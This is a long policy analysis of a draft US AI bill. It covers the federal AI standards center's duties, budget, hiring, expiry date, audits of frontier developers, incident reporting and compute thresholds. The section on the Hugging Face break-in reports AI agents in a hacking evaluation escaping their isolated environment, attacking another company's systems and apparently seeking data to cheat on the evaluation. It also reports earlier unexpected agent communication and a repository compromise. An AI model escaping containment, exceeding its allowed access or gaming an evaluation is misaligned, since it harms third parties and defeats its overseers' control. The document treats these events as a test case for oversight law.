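The law firm DLA Piper reported in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the draft incorporates text from a Senate bill to codify CAISI. That bill is the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, which Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell introduced with two colleagues in February as a successor to their 2024 bill. Comparing the two texts confirms this for two-thirds of the duties in the draft. The Senate bill's 17 functions reappear in the same order, often word for word, as duties (F) through (V), and its mission statement became duty (W).

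The grammar of the duties changes where the Senate text starts. Duties (A) through (E) begin with plain verbs such as "Conduct" and "Monitor," while those from (F) onward begin with forms such as "Supporting" and "Examining." The draft corrects one mistake in the Senate bill, which calls CISA the Cybersecurity and "Information" Security Agency. It omits the Senate bill's definitions of red-teaming, blue-teaming, synthetic content and watermarking, as well as its consortium of outside experts. It also omits a clause denying the director any new enforcement authority. That clause would have fit poorly with the draft's system of licensed auditors.

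Much of the rest resembles a separate line of House bills. In 2024 the House and Senate bills differed even on who would set up the center. The House bill named the under secretary of commerce who heads NIST, while the Senate bill named "the Director" without specifying which one, according to the *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology. Obernolte's 2024 bill already numbered its new section 5304. It required the under secretary to coordinate with some agencies and consult others, which probably explains why the draft mentions coordination in places but requires only consultation. Lieu's April bill kept the same structure under CAISI's name, and its clause on the yearly report opens in almost the same words as the draft's.

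The wrong letters probably come from this House line too. The version of the *AI Security and Innovation Act* dated June 16, 2026, puts evaluations in (1)(C) and the assessment of AI trends in (1)(G), the letters that the draft's consultation and report clauses cite. The House version is two weeks newer than the draft, so the drafters cannot have copied from it, but both texts could descend from an earlier one. If so, someone would have added the Senate duties and rearranged the list without updating the references. This would also explain the bottlenecks, since a duty to assess trends is a natural place to look for them.

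At least one passage has a third source. Duty (A) lists the same seven attacks in the same order as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, the part of the annual defense law that orders the Defense Department to write a security policy for its own AI systems. The draft uses this military list in guidance for private developers and evaluators.

Merging does not explain "foreign competitor." The Senate bill has "foreign adversaries" in its duty on data poisoning, and the June House text has "foreign adversary" throughout. Someone most likely replaced "adversary" with "competitor" in the draft's duties and missed the definition. The same edit seems to have turned "adversarial robustness" into "competitive robustness," although "adversarial" there had nothing to do with foreign countries. "Adversarial prompt injection" was left unchanged in duty (A). Nothing in the published texts shows whether the aim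 was to sound less hostile or to cover more countries.

Obernolte introduced the House bill as H.R. 9363 on June 18, with four cosponsors. The *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), a replacement text dated four days later, corrects the main faults. It uses "foreign adversary" consistently, extends the duty to consult to all of the director's tasks and omits the reference to bottlenecks. It also keeps the director's place in White House AI policy processes and the direct line to the NSC, in the draft's exact words. But it introduces new errors. It assigns the center to an "Under Secretary of Commerce for Standards and Innovation," although the official who heads NIST is the under secretary for standards and technology, and it gives the center different names in the new section and the table of contents.

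## The center's money, staff and expiry date

The center would need far more people to carry out its 27 duties than it has ever been able to pay. The draft would authorize $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2029, let the center charge fees to the companies it oversees, and let the commerce secretary hire specialists at salaries up to the Vice President's. All of this would end three years after enactment except a change to NIST's own hiring powers, which has no end date.

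### What $100 million would have to cover

The authorization covers section 102 and the rules for frontier developers in sections 111 and 112. The same $100 million would therefore pay for testing models and writing standards as well as handling incident reports and licensing auditors. Large developers would hire the auditors themselves, so the center would pay only to supervise them. The draft does not divide the money between the technical work and the supervision.

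The two published figures for the center's current budget, $10 million and $15 million, differ because of a loan. The $10 million is the center's appropriation, part of $55 million for AI work at NIST, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which House members asked for more. The $15 million figure, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, also counts a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026. The loan was partly meant to help federal agencies adopt AI securely.

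The administration also wants a larger center, though one much smaller than the draft's. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by two NIST officials, lists a request to raise the center's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027. IFP estimated the cost of two versions of the center, a limited one and one able to do everything set out for it in the AI Action Plan and Lutnick's 2025 statement.

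| Amount per year | What it represents |
|---|---|
| Up to $10 million | Appropriation for fiscal 2026 |
| About $15 million | The appropriation plus half of the loan |
| $26 million | IFP's limited center, with basic evaluations and baseline standards |
| $28 million | The administration's request for fiscal 2027 |
| $84 million | IFP's fully equipped center |
| $100 million | The draft's authorization |

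IFP based its estimates on conversations with people at AI evaluation organizations and on staff numbers at similar bodies. Developing evaluations and standards is the most expensive item in the larger version, at $24.6 million. Computing comes to less than $6 million, because IFP set it at 8% of the cost of staff and overhead. That seems low for an office testing the most advanced models, especially since IFP notes that finding the limits of a model's abilities means experimenting with many setups.

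The $84 million also excludes the cost of the draft's developer rules, which the center does not administer today. If IFP is right about the existing tasks, $100 million would leave about $16 million for the new ones. Obernolte told a House hearing in July that the center probably needs "closer to $100 million a year," according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A month earlier, he offered an amendment to put that amount into a separate bill on the center, which provides $20 million. He withdrew it because nobody could yet know exactly what the center would need, which suggests that the draft's figure is an informed guess.

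The funding would at least put the center on a level with its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute. The Associated Press's comparison of the two budgets implies that the institute gets roughly $80 million a year. The center would have slightly more, though it would also have to license auditors, which the British institute does not. These absolute amounts are more informative than shares of government spending, because testing a model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one. IFP compares shares, and finds that the center would get $850 million if the United States spent the same share of its government budget as Britain does.

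Getting the money would be harder than authorizing it. A House bill for fiscal 2027 would cut NIST's laboratory programs from $843.9 million the year before to $725.4 million, according to Gates and Szakal. A fully funded center would take nearly 14% of the reduced amount, so other NIST research would have to shrink further unless Congress added money. By November 2026, Congress had not settled the year's funding. The government was running on a stopgap law due to expire on December 11, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

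### Fees from auditors and large developers

The draft would give the center a second source of money. The director could charge licensed auditors and large frontier developers "reasonable fees" to recover the cost of carrying out sections 102, 111 and 112. The fees would go into a separate Treasury account, and the director could spend them in any year without a further appropriation.

A mandatory fee would be unusual for NIST. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* already has NIST charge for services such as calibrating instruments, but customers choose to order those services. A large developer would owe the center's fee even if it requested no services. It could also pay for work unrelated to its own models, because the recoverable costs include all of section 102, including the study of semiconductor supply chains.

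The director would have to set the fees by rule, which means publishing a proposal and considering public comments before making it final. Total fees could not exceed the center's costs, but the draft does not subtract appropriations from the costs that fees may recover. If Congress gave the center $100 million, the center could, on a literal reading, also collect fees for the same expenses and use the fees to expand. The main obstacle would be the requirement that fees be reasonable, which a company could ask a court to enforce.

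The draft also gives no formula for dividing the cost among large developers. An equal charge would be trivial for Google but much harder on a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold.

Section 112 has its own fee clause, which overlaps with the one in section 102. Under section 112 the director "shall" charge application and renewal fees that cover the cost of licensing, while under section 102 the director "may" charge. The center could also charge for the cost of handling incident reports under section 111, but it could spend the proceeds only on the 27 duties. None of those mentions the reports, so the center would probably have to pay for that work from its appropriation.

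Fees would make the center less dependent on Congress. The center could keep working if appropriators gave it nothing, as long as it had already finished the fee rule. But Congress can also use annual funding to discipline an office whose leaders it distrusts. Congress controls fees more closely in other parts of the Commerce Department. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), a draft spending bill for fiscal 2027, would let the International Trade Administration use $12 million in fees, an amount Congress would set in the bill. Under the Great American AI Act draft, appropriators would not set such an amount for the center each year.

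### Hiring at the Vice President's rate

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the July hearing that the experts who can test AI models could easily earn more in the private sector. On the federal pay scale, the top step of the highest ordinary grade, GS-15, paid $195,200 in the Washington area in 2025. IFP thinks the center would need to pay its scientists and engineers at least at the GS-15 level, and its senior researchers and team leaders more than that grade allows.

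The draft would let the secretary appoint "scientific, engineering, and professional personnel" outside the usual laws on federal appointments, job classification and pay. Basic pay could go as high as the Vice President's salary of about $290,000, nearly 50% more than the GS-15 maximum. Many experienced researchers at the leading AI companies still earn more, so the center would have to attract some people with the work itself. Kratsios suggested recruiting them for "tours of duty," after which they could go back to industry.

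The hiring power would be of little use without the larger appropriation, because higher salaries would quickly use up a small budget. IFP puts the full cost of an employee at about 1.8 times salary, or $350,000 for someone at the top of GS-15. At that cost, $10 million pays for about 28 people, with nothing left for computing or contractors, and $100 million pays for about 285. An employee paid at the Vice President's rate would cost around $520,000, so $10 million would cover only 19.

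NIST already has the same power, in almost identical words, but the U.S. Code lets the agency use it for no more than 15 people, and the authority expires on August 9, 2027. The draft would remove both limits, so NIST could hire any number of specialists this way, for any of its programs, with no end date.

The center's hiring power is in the new section 5304 of the 2020 AI law, which would expire after three years. The change to NIST's hiring power amends a different act and has no expiry clause, so it would outlast section 5304. NIST could presumably keep the center's specialists on the same terms if the center were still inside NIST when section 5304 lapsed, but the staff would have no such fallback if the secretary had placed the center elsewhere in the department.

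A comparison with section 242 shows how much freedom the secretary would have. That section would let the Labor Department hire AI experts quickly, but with many more restrictions:

| | Labor Department experts | Center staff |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum number | 20 at a time | None |
| Basic pay | Up to the top of GS-15 | Up to the Vice President's rate |
| Length of appointment | Two years, with an extension of up to two more | No limit |
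| Reports to Congress on the hires | Yearly | None specifically on these hires |
| When the hiring power ends | Experts already appointed may stay | No provision |

The looser hiring terms would help the center, which has to grow several times over in a few years. They would also let a secretary fill it with political allies, since "professional" covers many occupations and the draft does not require open competition. The draft also does not require the director to tell Congress whom the secretary hired or what they earn.

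### A timetable from enactment to expiry

Most of the draft's deadlines count from the day it becomes law. If that day were January 1, 2027, and everyone used all the time available, the main dates would be these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2, 2027 | Last day for the secretary to establish the center |
| June 2, 2027 | Last day to appoint a director |
| June 30, 2027 | Last day to open the channels for incident reports |
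| January 1, 2028 | Large developers must have published their safety frameworks and hired licensed auditors; the GAO report and the director's first report on incidents are due |
| September 30, 2029 | The last fiscal year with authorized funding ends |
| January 1, 2030 | The center's section, the developer rules and the bar on state AI laws all expire |

The audits would run for two years at most. Large developers would have to engage an auditor every six months, so there would be rounds in January and July of 2028 and 2029. A fifth round would be due on the day the law expired.

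Even two years may be optimistic. Before any developer could hire an auditor, the director would have to write licensing rules, take public comments on them and assess the applicants. A director who started on June 2 would have seven months to do this. The draft sets no deadline for the licensing rules and makes no allowance for developers if there are no licensed auditors by January 2028. In that case, the first audits would probably be delayed without any change to the expiry date.

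The draft also requires developers and auditors to keep audit records for at least five years. But the section containing that requirement would expire two years after the first audit, and a company could then argue that it was free to delete the records.

The last authorized fiscal year would end three months before the center's statute expires. This gap alone would do little harm, because money Congress had already appropriated would remain available until spent and the center could still collect fees. But any delay in enactment would widen the gap, because it would push back the expiry date without changing the authorized fiscal years. If the draft became law in January 2028, the authorization for fiscal 2027 would be useless and the center would operate for 15 months after the last authorized year.

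Planning would be a bigger problem. Gates and Szakal's presentation shows that NIST already had its fiscal 2028 budget on its agenda in June 2026, more than 15 months before that year begins. On the same schedule, NIST would start planning for fiscal 2030 around the middle of 2028, after a single round of audits. It would have to prepare a full year's budget for a center whose statute might cover only the first three months of that year.

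### The case for and against an expiry date

AI changes quickly enough that any law on it may need revising within a few years. The draft's definition of a frontier model is evidently expected to become outdated, because section 111 requires the director to recommend updates to it every year. Congress would receive two sets of recommendations, in January 2028 and January 2029, before it had to decide on renewal. An expiry date would give members a reason to act on them and to ask whether the audits had found anything useful.

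The expiry date would also limit the harm from a mistake. No federal agency has supervised AI developers this way before. Both the companies and the states would give something up, and a trial period makes that easier to accept. Since the bar on state laws would lapse on the same day, companies that wanted to keep it would have a reason to support renewing the center and the audits as well.

That link could also hurt the center. The bar on state laws is among the most disputed parts of the draft, and a fight over extending it could delay a renewal that most members would otherwise support. Congress did not pass the 2024 bills on the center, which is a discouraging sign. Under the draft, Congress would have to pass another law by a fixed date to keep the center's legal mandate, so opponents could end the mandate by preventing a vote.

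The expiry date would also weaken the law while it was still in force. An auditing firm would have to develop its methods, obtain a license and hire expensive staff for a market that might last two years. Some firms would decide against it, and a shortage of auditors would make the trial less informative. The center could have trouble recruiting for the same reason, although a researcher who planned to stay only two years might not mind.

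American Action Forum criticizes the last two administrations for relying on executive orders and guidance that can change with each election. But if the bill were enacted in January 2027, the center's statute would expire about a year into the next president's term, so a president who disliked the center could simply let the statute expire.

The draft gives some other programs more time than the center. The Labor Department's new research hub on AI and work would run for four years and its expert workshops for five, while the law on sharing information about cyber threats would continue through 2035. It is hard to see why workshops should be guaranteed for longer than the office that tests AI models for national security risks.

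The case for an expiry date is much stronger for the audits and disclosure rules, which are new, than for the center, which has been testing models since 2024. Congress could let sections 111 and 112 lapse after a trial period and leave section 102 in force. Under the draft, the center would not have to close in 2030, but the commerce secretary would again decide its future.

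## The center's powers over frontier AI developers

CAISI's current work with AI developers is voluntary. Sections 111 and 112 of the draft would give the center legal authority over the developers of the largest models. Those developers would have to report safety incidents to the center. The biggest developers would also have to open their records and systems to auditors licensed by the center. The center could order extra audits but could not block a model's release. Violations could lead to a federal lawsuit.

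### Which companies the rules would cover

Coverage under the draft depends on computing power and revenue. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $50 million in revenue the year before. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue is a large frontier developer and has more duties.

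| Duty | Frontier developer (over $50 million) | Large frontier developer (over $500 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk | No | Yes |
| Publish a report on each new frontier model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Hire a licensed auditor every six months | No | Yes |

A company with less revenue would have no duties under either section, however powerful its model. The exemption makes sense for a university spin-off, but it would also cover a start-up that had raised billions of dollars and had no sales yet.

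The definition of an affiliate covers only companies linked "through an intermediary." Read literally, it would not count the revenue of a parent company that directly owns an AI laboratory. The drafters very likely did not intend this.

Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk. The draft defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will cause death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from the model helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon using information that is not publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover discrimination or job losses.

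### What developers would have to publish

Within a year of enactment, a large developer would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The developer would choose its own risk thresholds and explain how it tests models against them, protects model weights and responds to incidents. The framework would also have to cover models the developer uses only internally. If the developer made a significant change to the framework, it would have 30 days to publish the new version and justify it.

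The company would also have to "comply with" its framework, so breaking a promise in it would violate federal law. A cautious legal department might therefore promise very little. The audits would partly guard against this, because the auditor would judge whether the framework was good enough as well as whether the company had followed it.

All frontier developers, including those too small for the audits, would have to publish a report on each new model by the time they released it. The report would describe the model's intended uses and restrictions and give the results of any catastrophic risk assessments. In these reports, developers could not knowingly make false statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, but this ban does not cover the framework. Developers could redact trade secrets and security details if they explained why and kept the original text for five years.

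### Who would write the detailed rules

The commerce secretary would write the regulations for section 111, in consultation with the center's director, and the director would write those for section 112. Both would have to publish proposals and take public comments first.

The secretary's power is the broader of the two. Regulations under section 111 may set "thresholds, methodologies, and other considerations" for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. A secretary who favored strict regulation could use this wording to create something close to a national safety standard, though companies would probably challenge it in court. Another secretary could limit the rules to forms and filing procedures.

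The director would have to decide how auditors apply for licenses, what counts as a conflict of interest and what every audit must include. This is considerable authority for the head of a small office, but the secretary could dismiss the director over unwelcome rules.

### One audit from start to finish

Suppose again that the draft became law on January 1, 2027. That year, an auditing firm would apply to the center for a license to act as an IVO. The firm's application would include a plan describing its tests, how it would check that a developer had fixed any problems, and how it would keep its methods current.

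The director could license the firm only after finding that every element of its plan was adequate to ensure that the models the firm audited reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation." That requirement would be hard to meet, given how far the standard test for agent hijacking fell short. A director who applied it literally might license no firms, so a practical director would have to interpret it loosely.

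The draft defines an acceptable level as one at which a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the size and probability of each. If the benefits and harms are all in dollars, a model with $20 billion in expected benefits could pass despite a 50% chance of causing a $30 billion disaster, because the expected loss would be $15 billion. The draft does not specify whose benefits count or how to weigh deaths against revenue. Unless the regulations settle these questions, two competent auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

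The firm would also have to show its independence from the AI industry, although its audit customers would all be AI developers. The draft addresses this with disclosure of funding sources and checks on staff, but the developer would still choose its own auditor. As in financial auditing, a firm that is too strict may lose the client.

By January 1, 2028, the developer would have to hire a licensed auditing firm. It would have to give the auditors timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The developer could impose narrow security and confidentiality rules, and the auditors' report would have to describe any material limits on their access.

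The audit report would go to the director. It would list failures and recommend corrections, and the lead auditor would sign it and certify its accuracy. The developer would then have 30 days from the end of the audit to send the center its own report. This would summarize the findings, state what the company had done or intended to do about them, and include the auditor's signed opinion on whether those steps were adequate.

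The auditor's report and the developer's answer both come after the audit ends, but only the answer has a deadline. If the auditor is slow, the developer's answer could therefore be due before the report is written.

Within 14 days of filing its answer, the developer would have to tell the auditor which corrections, "if any," it had made. Section 112 does not directly require a developer to follow the auditor's recommendations, so a company could receive a damning report, describe modest plans in response, attach the auditor's opinion that they were inadequate, and still meet its duties under the section.

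The auditor would keep monitoring the developer between audits. If new information undermined an earlier finding, the auditor would have seven days to notify the director, and the developer would have another seven days to respond. The director could also order an extra audit, for example after a critical safety incident or to check whether another auditor could reproduce the first one's findings.

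### Referrals and penalties

The draft is inconsistent about who would refer violations for enforcement. Section 102 makes the center responsible for referring matters arising from audits to the US Attorney General. Section 112 instead lets an IVO refer violations "on the Director's own initiative," which makes little sense if the IVO is acting. An earlier version probably gave this power to the director. The change looks deliberate, since auditors also make the referrals in the summary from Trahan's office.

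One kind of referral would be mandatory. If an auditor decided that a developer's failure to comply with section 112 posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have seven days to notify the Attorney General and any state attorneys general who had opted in.

A court could then impose a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a new violation. A large developer that filed its post-audit report 30 days late could owe up to $30 million. That is about 6% of annual revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold, but only 0.06% for one with revenue of $50 billion, which might find paying easier than complying. The same daily maximum applies to smaller developers under section 111, so reporting an incident 30 days late could cost a company with annual revenue of just over $50 million more than half of that revenue.

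The penalty in section 112 would apply only if a developer fails to hire an auditor, denies access, skips the post-audit report, makes a material misrepresentation in that report, or fails to keep records. It would not cover refusing an extra audit that the director ordered or missing the seven-day deadline between audits. The Attorney General could still ask a court to order compliance in those cases, because the power to seek an injunction covers the whole section.

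The draft also lets state attorneys general sue, but gives the federal government priority. A state could not sue a company over violations that the U.S. Attorney General was already pursuing, and a federal suit would pause an existing state suit. State suits would matter most under an administration that did not want to enforce the law, but its Attorney General could file a weak case and delay the states until that case ended.

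The director would have to revoke an IVO's license if a model it had verified fell short of acceptable risk mitigation, even if the IVO had audited the model carefully. In return, an IVO would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had audited. The one exception is willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which a victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. This clause is evidently adapted from the law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products, since it still contains the phrase "covered countermeasure administered to" the victim.

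### Reporting safety incidents

A frontier developer would have to report a critical safety incident to the center within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer would have to report it to a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. The sponsors' summary lists the center as the recipient of the 24-hour report, but the draft's text names law enforcement, as does the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*.

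The difference matters because the 15-day rule applies "except as provided" in the clause on imminent risk. A company could argue that the urgent report replaces the ordinary one, leaving the center to learn about the most dangerous incidents from the police or the news. The commerce secretary might be able to close this gap by regulation, but it would be safer for Congress to require both reports.

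California's frontier AI law, SB 53, already sets similar deadlines. It generally gives companies 15 days to report when unauthorized access or loss of control leads to injury or damage, and 24 hours when people are in imminent danger, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The draft's reporting requirement does not depend on injury or damage.

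The draft's definition also includes any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures," with no minimum severity. Every successful jailbreak of a frontier model is arguably such a failure, and users find them frequently. The director would have to review every report from a developer, so a literal reading could overwhelm the center with trivial cases.

The draft would also require a second confidential channel, through which large developers could report catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. It does not clearly require developers to use this channel, so the center would receive these reports only if companies chose to send them or the secretary required them by regulation.

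### The Hugging Face break-in as a test case

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke out of an isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes much of the activity to an unreleased research model and says its GPT-5.6 Sol model was also involved. The company had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do. The agents were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on the evaluation.

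"Loss of control" is the part of the draft's definition that fits best. The draft does not explain the term, but it would be hard to exclude agents that left their test environment and attacked another company. A failure of risk-mitigation measures is also arguable. The safeguards that OpenAI had turned off did not fail, but the isolation meant to contain the models did. The remaining part, on theft of or tampering with model weights, would apply only if the agents had reached the weights of a frontier model, and breaking into a platform that hosts models would not be enough.

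OpenAI would have had to file the report because the models were its own. Hugging Face could have used the channel for members of the public, but the director does not have to review those reports. The break-in does not appear to have posed an imminent risk of death or injury, so the 15-day deadline would have applied.

Fortune had reported OpenAI's disclosure by July 21, so the report would have been due by August 5 at the latest, and earlier if OpenAI had discovered the break-in well before disclosing it. OpenAI published its detailed account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on August 26. The center could therefore have had a formal report at least three weeks before that account, though the draft requires little more than the incident's date, why it qualifies and whether it involved internal use.

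An earlier report might have been more useful. In May, OpenAI's agents began communicating in unexpected ways through an internal software repository, and in early July they compromised the repository and caused an outage. If OpenAI had noticed the May activity at the time and treated it as a loss of control, the center could have known about it before the break-in. The center would also have needed staff who could recognize why the report mattered.

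The reporting duty would apply only if at least one of the models involved was a frontier model. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in December that relying on a threshold of 10^26 operations had left the incident outside the scope of regulation, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If he is right, OpenAI would not have had to report the break-in under the draft either. Outsiders cannot easily check this because AI companies usually keep their training compute secret, and the draft does not include compute in its list of what developers must publish about each model.

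After the incident, OpenAI asked California to require companies to monitor models for dangerous behavior during training and testing. The draft partly addresses this, because a large developer's framework must cover internal use. But the public report on a model is due only at release, so a research model that was never released would not need one.

### A worked example of the compute threshold

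The draft adds up the operations in a model's original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification by its developer. A common rule of thumb is that the original run takes six operations per parameter (a number the model adjusts as it learns) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data.

The first row of the table uses plausible guesses from the forum LessWrong. In a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models might have about 450 billion active parameters and have trained on 60 tokens per active parameter, or 27 trillion tokens in all. The other two rows show invented amounts of further training.

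| Stage | Operations | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Original training: 6 × 450 billion × 27 trillion | 7.3 × 10^25 | 7.3 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning before release | 2.0 × 10^25 | 9.3 × 10^25 |
| Fine-tuning for a later update | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.03 × 10^26 |

This model would be just below the threshold at release and would become a frontier model only with the update. The developer could avoid the rules by making the update slightly smaller. If the model did cross the threshold, it is unclear whether the developer would have to publish a report. That duty covers new models and those with a "substantial modification," which means a significant change in how the developer deploys the model. An update that only improves the model's answers might not qualify.

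The draft does not mention the computing power used to produce training data. A developer could train a very large model for internal use and then train a smaller one on its outputs. The large model would be a frontier model, but the smaller one could stay below the threshold even if it had learned most of the large model's dangerous skills.

### Anthropic's disclosure

The threshold looked much weaker after December 4, 2026, when Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company had released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that had advanced the frontier. The figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, according to backslashN, so the draft's rule on fine-tuning would not bring these models back under the draft.

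Anthropic would probably still be a large frontier developer. "Most" suggests that some of its models used more, and a company with enough revenue needs only one frontier model to qualify. But the risk framework, public reports and incident reports apply to a company's frontier models, so the law could cover Anthropic without covering most of its 2026 releases.

Compute is also a rough guide to ability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Anthropic data on three successive Claude Sonnet models. Their results from the first stage of training were nearly identical, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Reinforcement learning can make a model considerably more capable after that first stage. The draft counts the operations used in reinforcement learning, but the total does not show how much they improved the model.

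Efficiency gains make a fixed threshold easier to avoid over time. The draft covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Nesov guessed that new training methods in 2026 made each operation about three times as effective. If so, a developer could now use about 10^26 operations to match a model that once took 3 × 10^26.

Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers since June. With that threshold, the rules would clearly cover the model in the worked example from its original training onward. McCandlish acknowledged that the lower threshold could affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, which makes the proposal harder to dismiss as self-serving.

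Critics usually object that a low threshold covers too many models. The research group Epoch AI found that regulators who use a compute threshold must either cope with a growing number of models or raise the threshold over time. The draft's revenue tests reduce this problem because only companies with substantial sales would have duties, so lowering the threshold would add more models than companies.

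*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended using compute to choose which models to evaluate, then using the evaluations to decide what precautions those models need. The paper also urged regulators to update the thresholds and combine them with other measures. The draft follows some of this advice by requiring large developers to assess what their frontier models can do. But it would not cover a model below the compute threshold, however dangerous its capabilities, and the director could only recommend a new threshold to Congress. The classified process under the June 2 executive order avoids this problem because it selects models by their cyber abilities. A combined rule could cover any model that exceeded either a compute threshold or a capability threshold, though someone would have to test the smaller models to learn whether they qualified.

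### The confidentiality conflict

Section 102's protection for company information seems to conflict with section 112. The new section 5304(d) protects information that a covered entity gives the center "pursuant to subsection (c)," which lists the center's 27 duties. The center could not publish this information without the entity's consent, and no federal, state, local or tribal government could use it to regulate the activity it concerned. But one of the 27 duties is to receive audit results and refer matters arising from them for enforcement.

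A developer facing a penalty would read the protection broadly. It is clearly a covered entity, since it has shown that it can develop advanced AI. Its post-audit report would go to the center, which would receive audit results under one of the duties in subsection (c). A penalty based on the report would use the developer's information to regulate it, and 5304(d) has no exception for sections 111 and 112. On this reading, the government could hardly punish a lie in a post-audit report, because the report would be the main evidence.

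The government would argue that 5304(d) covers only what companies share under the center's voluntary programs. Section 112 requires a large developer to submit its post-audit report, and the provision on another of the center's duties refers to audit reports "submitted under section 112." Section 112 also has its own exemption from the Freedom of Information Act for audit material, which would be unnecessary if 5304(d) already covered that material. Courts generally try not to read one part of a law in a way that defeats another.

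The government's reading is stronger, and some enforcement would still be possible even if the government lost. The protection concerns the activities of the entity that supplied the information. An audit report comes from the auditor, so the government could arguably use it against the developer. An auditor could also send a referral to the Attorney General without going through the center.

Companies also have reason to dislike the government's reading as applied to incident reports. Section 111 requires the director to restrict access to the reports but does not exempt them from the Freedom of Information Act. If 5304(d) did not cover the reports, a company would have to rely on that law's general exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets. That could discourage the candid reporting the center would need.

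Congress could resolve most of this conflict by adding a sentence to 5304(d) that excludes information submitted under sections 111 and 112, and by protecting incident reports separately. Otherwise, the first large penalty would likely prompt a lawsuit that could easily outlast the law, which expires after three years.

### Tester or regulator

The confidentiality clause exists because the center's testing depends on developers' trust. They would have good reason to stop supplying models if a bad result could lead to a penalty. The center may not be able to keep that trust while supervising the same companies.

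Senators Young and Cantwell's February bill would keep the center out of enforcement, while Obernolte and Trahan chose to combine enforcement with its other roles. Obernolte's position has changed since his 2024 bill, which relied on voluntary cooperation. His stand-alone bill of July 2026 also proposes audits, according to Baeza Garcia.

The best argument for combining the roles is expertise. To judge an auditor's plan, the center would have to know which tests work, and it learns that by testing models itself. A separate regulator would have to hire the same scarce specialists or depend on the center's advice. Car safety is a precedent because one federal agency does both jobs, but it doesn't need a carmaker's permission to test a car.

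Under the draft, the center's staff could test a model only with the developer's consent. Section 112 gives the right of access to auditors, and the director could demand the auditors' reports and supporting materials. If developers became less willing to allow this testing, the center could receive many audit reports but lose its direct experience of the newest models, which would make it less able to judge the quality of the audits.

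If the center found a dangerous capability during a voluntary test, the confidentiality clause would bar the government from using the result to regulate the company. But the director could order an extra audit to monitor changes in risk, and the auditor might find the same capability. The company would suspect that the test had prompted the order, and the director would have trouble proving otherwise. Separating the testing staff from the staff who handle audits would help, but the draft does not require it.

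The White House may be a bigger obstacle than the companies. It has been skeptical of strict requirements for AI developers, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Some developers have asked for more regulation. OpenAI, for example, wants California to strengthen a law it once lobbied against, though one expert told Quiroz-Gutierrez that stricter rules could also help the company by hindering its competitors.

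Under the draft, private auditors would inspect the companies and courts would impose the penalties, so the center would be less of a regulator than an agency that does both and writes the rules. Combining testing and audit work in one center seems workable if Congress separates the two staffs and gives the center its own right to test frontier models. Without that right, Young and Cantwell's approach would better protect the center's existing testing, but it would leave supervision of the developers to someone else.

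## The rules that already govern federal agencies' use of AI

Sections 111 and 112 of the draft would create duties for companies that build AI. Federal agencies that use AI already have duties, most of which come from OMB rather than Congress. Agencies have to test AI that could seriously affect people's rights or safety, monitor how it performs, and stop using it if they can't meet OMB's standards. But each agency decides which of its systems these standards cover, and the law that requires agencies to publish lists of their AI uses is due to lapse by early 2028.

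### OMB's memoranda

On April 3, 2025, OMB Director Russell Vought issued the two main memoranda on AI in federal agencies. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21) covers how agencies use AI, and *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22) covers how they buy it. Both replaced Biden-era memoranda but kept much of their structure, including chief AI officers and yearly inventories of AI uses.

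M-25-21 applies to nearly every executive agency, including independent regulators. Each agency had 60 days to name a chief AI officer, who maintains the agency's inventory of AI uses and oversees compliance. The officer must also promote AI within the agency and can waive the safeguards for a particular system. Larger agencies also need a governance board, led by a deputy secretary or someone of equal rank, with members from offices such as privacy and civil rights.

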